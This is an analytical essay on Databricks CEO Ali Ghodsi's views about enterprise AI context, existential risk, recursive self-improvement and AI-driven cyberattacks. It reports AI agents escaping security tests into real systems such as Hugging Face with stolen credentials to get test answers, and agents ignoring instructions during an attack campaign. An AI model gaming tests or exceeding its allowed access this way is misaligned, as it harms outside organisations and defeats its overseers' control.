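The strongest evidence against him comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

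An agent with a one-hour horizon can fix a small bug, while one with a 27-hour horizon, or several working days, can take on a project. No amount of company knowledge would have let the models of early 2025 do that reliably. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so they are a better guide to programming than to work like negotiating with a supplier. The horizons are also measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for many businesses. Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI no longer needs to get smarter.

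Mathematics is a cleaner case because most of the context is in print. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Mathematicians had published the arguments long before, but no AI had been able to work through them.

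Databricks' own history also counts against Ghodsi's stronger statements. *Databricks & the Future of the Firm* (Horowitz and McGuiness, 2026) reports that three years ago a person was involved in every interaction on the company's platform, and that agents now send more queries than people do. Customers were already keeping their data there in 2023. Databricks has since built better tools for agents, but agents could hardly have taken over so much of the traffic without better models. Ghodsi himself said in June that AI lets Databricks write software ten times faster, and that the company could not have entered the security market this way five years ago.

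Researchers could test this directly by asking an older and a newer model the same questions about a company, with and without the company's context, and comparing the gains. Databricks is well placed to do this because it offers several labs' models on the same customer data. Without such a test, the evidence supports a more modest claim, that many companies would gain more this year from sorting out their data, permissions and processes than from a better model, but it doesn't show that smarter models have stopped mattering.

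### What Databricks gains from the argument

When Ghodsi described the problem of capturing context on 4 June, the interviewer cut in with "Databricks. That's what you do." Ghodsi then talked about Genie. The CNBC interview also moved from the context problem to the product in a single exchange. When the latest version of Genie came out in November 2026, he told Oreskovic, without giving a measure, that it had made him "a 10x better CEO" than a year earlier.

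In an interview summarised by Xu Chao (2026) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Databricks' sales chief, Ron Gabrisko, says that models will become more alike and that how good their answers are depends on a company's own data. The article calls this context the moat of business AI, meaning what protects a seller from competitors, and puts Databricks' AI revenue at about $1.7 billion.

Ghodsi's advice has also tended to match what his company was selling. He recommended small custom models in 2023, just after Databricks had bought MosaicML to train them, and he recommends context now that it sells Genie. That pattern is a reason to check his bolder statements, and some are wrong, including his claim that nobody else is working on context. RelationalAI's chief executive, Molham Aref, makes the same case as Ghodsi in SiliconANGLE's *Enterprise AI needs a context layer* (2026), though their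 agreement is weak evidence because both sell what they recommend. Anthropic's November tools let Claude join video calls and start on the work while people are still talking, which collects context that no database holds. The analysts Dave Vellante and George Gilbert back Ghodsi in SiliconANGLE's *Forget AGI. The real prize is enterprise AGI* (2026), but their article is more useful as criticism of the labs' strategy than as evidence for his claim, because they mostly argue about where companies can gain an edge over rivals.

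Ghodsi's interest in making this claim doesn't refute it. The customer with two meanings of "active" has a real problem regardless of who points it out, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reach a similar view of what slows AI down.

The labs have the opposite incentive, because they sell intelligence and need customers and investors to believe that the next model will be worth its cost. Anthropic's prospectus, which Oreskovic quotes, values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and describes making those workers more productive as the company's near-term opportunity. Investors should ask how much of that gain would come from a smarter model and how much from years of reorganisation that Anthropic doesn't control.

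## His view of existential risk and of cyberattacks

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction of the proposal, although they all run companies that compete to build those models.

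Ghodsi discussed the subject the same month with Martin Casado and Sarah Wang, two partners at a16z, in an episode called *Databricks CEO on AI Pacing, Cyber Risk, and the Enterprise*. "I don't think there's existential risk right now," he says in a clip from the conversation. He doubts that recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, could escape its makers' control. He thinks people should worry about cyberattacks instead.

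### "Right now"

In the clip, Ghodsi is talking about the present, and he could hold that view while expecting serious danger in five years. His CEOInterviews page gives a broader version from the same conversation, in which he puts the existential risk of AI "close to zero". That wording comes from an AI-assisted summary, so it is weaker evidence than the clip. He may well have said both, but a reader who sees only "close to zero" will probably take it as a forecast.

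This matters for pacing because a slowdown would apply to models that the labs have not built yet. Someone who thinks today's models are safe could still want later ones developed more slowly. Ghodsi doesn't take a position on Amodei's proposal in his quoted remarks, and his other views don't settle the question. He might oppose a slowdown because he sees no danger to humanity, or welcome one because it would give companies time to repair their software.

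On existential risk, he has also said that "leaders have responsibility to not freak people out unnecessarily", unless they have a very good reason, and that people are in different places in their "mind space". The CEOInterviews page quotes this without a date or setting. It would fit the September conversation, but he could have said it elsewhere. It is a weak argument against Amodei, who presumably believes that he has a very good reason and could agree with Ghodsi about how leaders should talk while disagreeing about the danger.

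### His argument against a runaway loop

Ghodsi argues that recursive self-improvement could not keep getting faster because of the resources it requires. Even if a model could design a better one, somebody would still have to train it, and each generation has needed more electricity, chips and engineers than the one before. Some training runs also fail, which is very expensive at this scale. So even an AI that was brilliant at research would spend much of its time waiting for data centres.

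Ghodsi made an earlier version of this argument in 2023, when he and Horowitz discussed whether a "super AGI" might decide to destroy humanity. He pointed out that asking a model a question is cheap but training a new one is extremely expensive, whereas a person can learn something new as easily as recall it. He said he would change his mind if anyone could train a model as good as the best in ten minutes, because somebody would then tell it to write a million versions of itself and keep the smarter ones. After perhaps a year it would find a slightly more efficient design that cut the training time to two minutes, and the loop would be under way. In that case, he said, "we're kind of fucked".

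Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new generation of models takes twelve months, four for research and eight for building data centres and training. If each generation of AI halves the research time, the next generation takes ten months, the one after that nine, and the one after that eight and a half. However clever the AI becomes, a generation never takes less than eight months. This limit is Ghodsi's point, and it is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to appear within days.

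But the loop in this example keeps going. It settles into a faster pace, and each new model is still better than the last. The eight months can also shrink, because better training methods get more out of the same chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. People found those improvements. If AI starts to find such improvements faster, it loosens the limit Ghodsi relies on, much as ten minutes became two in his own story.

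### What the labs report

The labs' own figures are the best available evidence of how far such a loop has progressed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the exact number should be treated with some caution.

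Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies only a modest speedup. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. This is a rough calculation because it treats a share of the work as a share of the time, but it explains why the present level fits Ghodsi's view and why the rise from under 1% in six months should worry him.

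OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. The monitoring figure is directly relevant to Ghodsi's point about failed runs, because an agent that notices a fault early can save most of the cost.

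Other figures in the report support his argument. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Those agents also run on chips, which he says are scarce, so automated research competes with training for them.

In 2023 Ghodsi gave another reason for calm, saying that AI was "very far away" from building its own successors automatically and that "Nobody's really doing that." The second claim is no longer true. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ghodsi's case therefore depends much more on cost than it did in 2023.

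Two other sceptics give reasons besides cost. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher known for his work on open models, calls the process "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that models are becoming central to AI research but expects friction to cancel much of the gain, partly because agents added to a problem increasingly duplicate work. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that each increase in intelligence may be harder to design than the last. His example was Intel, which had long used thousands of engineers and large numbers of computers to design better chips without setting off an intelligence explosion.

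Naam's comparison is useful but incomplete. A lab with enough chips can copy a model roughly a thousand times overnight, which Intel could not do with its best engineer. Lambert's point about repetition is the better answer, because a thousand copies of one researcher tend to have the same ideas. If either man is right, AI research could speed up a lot without accelerating out of control. The labs' figures are consistent with that, and also with the early part of a faster loop.

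### Dangers that need no loop

Ghodsi could be right about recursive self-improvement and still be wrong about existential risk. A terrorist group could use an existing model to help make a pathogen. A government could give AI systems control of its weapons or power grid and later be unable to regain it. Neither disaster requires a model that builds its own successor, so limited supplies of power and chips would not prevent them once somebody has trained a capable enough model.

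He seemed more alert to this in 2023. Horowitz told him that "no LLM has ever decided to do anything" and that machines were not on a path to free will. Marc Andreessen, the firm's other founder, had compared the fear of killer AI to a fear of toasters. Ghodsi disagreed with the comparison. He said that a model could reason, could start doing things if someone connected it to robots, and could do "a lot of damage" if they let it run free. He said an AI with that level of intelligence and control over things would be "a big risk", though he didn't expect one very soon.

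Companies have since connected models to many things, mostly software rather than robots. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to get the answers to the test, using stolen credentials and several software flaws.

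Other labs had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, while a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. This partly excuses the models, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

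None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, and the agents were trying to get test results, not power. In that sense the incidents are consistent with Ghodsi's "right now". But they fit poorly with his presentation of cyberattacks as the realistic alternative to fears about losing control of AI. These cyberattacks happened because developers lost control of AI, briefly and on a small scale, and no model had to improve itself first.

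### The danger he does fear

Ghodsi expects attackers to use agents that work faster than any human security team can respond. He foresees outages, economic damage and people getting hurt, and he proposes automating the defence as well. According to the summary on his CEOInterviews page, he said that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use as a weapon had shrunk from years to hours.

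This interval matters because customers take time to install software patches. When a vendor announces a flaw and releases a patch, attackers can study both to work out how to exploit the flaw, and every customer who hasn't yet installed the patch is a target. A company that took a month to install patches was fairly safe when attackers needed a year to work out an exploit.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which the interval between disclosure and attack was short. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use around the world. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and obtained a list of targets from a scanning service. They broke into the first real victim in under four hours. The full campaign began the next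 morning and compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

Seven weeks later, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, leaked before a patch was ready. Attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the patch was released, so defenders had no time to install it first. "Hours" is therefore a fair description of the worst cases.

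The overall numbers also support him. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but at that rate the number exploited rises from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

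Automated defence is harder than automated discovery, and defenders are so far much better at automating the search for flaws than the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. An agent can search code around the clock, but somebody has to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else, and then thousands of customers have to install it. Ghodsi is right that people alone can't keep up, and defenders will need to automate the repairs too.

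a16z's own advice goes further than buying better tools. In a message to the companies it invests in, de la Garza and Lackey (2026), in *Patch or Die*, suggested that leaders consider doubling their security spending, delaying new products until engineers have patched every vulnerability, and switching off old systems that nobody looks after. They also warned that "every AI agent is an insider threat", because companies design their defences to keep attackers out and an agent is already inside.

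That warning is awkward for Databricks, which sells agents. Ghodsi wants businesses to give AI more context, which in practice means access to more of their documents, conversations and data. That access also makes an agent more dangerous if it makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it. He blames security approvals for slow adoption, but they are sometimes the only point at which a person asks whether an agent should be able to read the payroll. Good access controls, which Databricks also sells, can reduce this conflict but can't remove it.

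### Lakewatch and the market for defence

Databricks entered the security business in 2026 with a product called Lakewatch. Ghodsi argues that older security products make customers load in selected data at great expense, and that they won't be able to keep up with attacking agents. He says the threat predates Claude Mythos, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. His example is people who used OpenAI's earlier o3 model "to hack the kernel of Linux". He is probably referring to the security researcher Sean Heelan, who used o3 in 2025 to find a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. "Hack" is too strong a word for this, because finding a flaw is an early step in an attack.

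Ghodsi plays down a danger that might lead governments to restrict AI, and plays up one that his company sells protection against. Nearly everyone who measures the threat of cyberattacks also has a financial interest in defences against them. GreyNoise and VulnCheck sell security services, and a16z invests in security start-ups. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, noted the irony that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from cyber-defence tools just after the Hugging Face break-in had raised fears of rogue AI. The schools that lost control of their print servers are still good evidence of the threat, and Ghodsi's ranking of the dangers would be reasonable for a business leader with nothing to sell, because a company can do something about its unpatched servers this week and very little about human extinction.

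His view that cyberattacks are serious but survivable has some historical support. Lackey (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, recalls that in 1998 seven hackers told a US Senate committee they could take down the internet in about half an hour, and that nobody in the field was surprised. In 2002 alone, researchers found serious flaws in several of the programs that ran most of the internet. Security teams stopped their other work to fix what they could, then did the same the next week. The internet survived, and Lackey thinks the return of those conditions is in some ways good news. However, the attackers of 2002 were people, who could not break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

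### Open models and regulation

In his October 2023 interview with Beltran, Ghodsi called for the right kind of regulation and said that society had to mitigate the risks of AI. He was much clearer about what regulation he opposed. At a conference that autumn, he called limits on open models, whose weights anyone can download, a "horrible, horrendous" idea that would "put a stop to all innovation", according to Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak*. The limits he had in mind were meant to keep such models from people who would misuse them, but he argued that nobody fully understood how AI models work and that researchers needed open ones to find out.

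Naveen Rao, who had just sold his start-up MosaicML to Databricks, went further at the same event. He said that cost alone would prevent any existential risk for a long time, and that people should concentrate on real threats such as disinformation and the safety of robots. Some of this resembles what Ghodsi had told Horowitz weeks earlier, but Ghodsi's claims were less sweeping. He had described how falling costs could bring the danger back, and he did not call the people who worried about it foolish.

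Ghodsi had also told Horowitz that limits wouldn't work. The source code of LLaMA, the Meta model that set off the boom in open AI, was a couple of pages long, and its weights had leaked. Developers could also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a bigger one's answers, so some abilities of even a closed model would gradually spread to other models.

The attack on the print servers is a problem for his position. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, and they ignored an instruction to leave 28 countries alone. A company that serves a closed model can watch for such use and cut off the account, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Ghodsi's point about leaks is still a strong objection to any ban by a single country, especially now that many of the best open models are Chinese. Defenders benefit from open models too, since a school or a hospital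 can run one on its own machines without sending its security records to a lab. But the more seriously he takes attacks by cheap agents, the harder it is for him to dismiss every limit on the models that power them.
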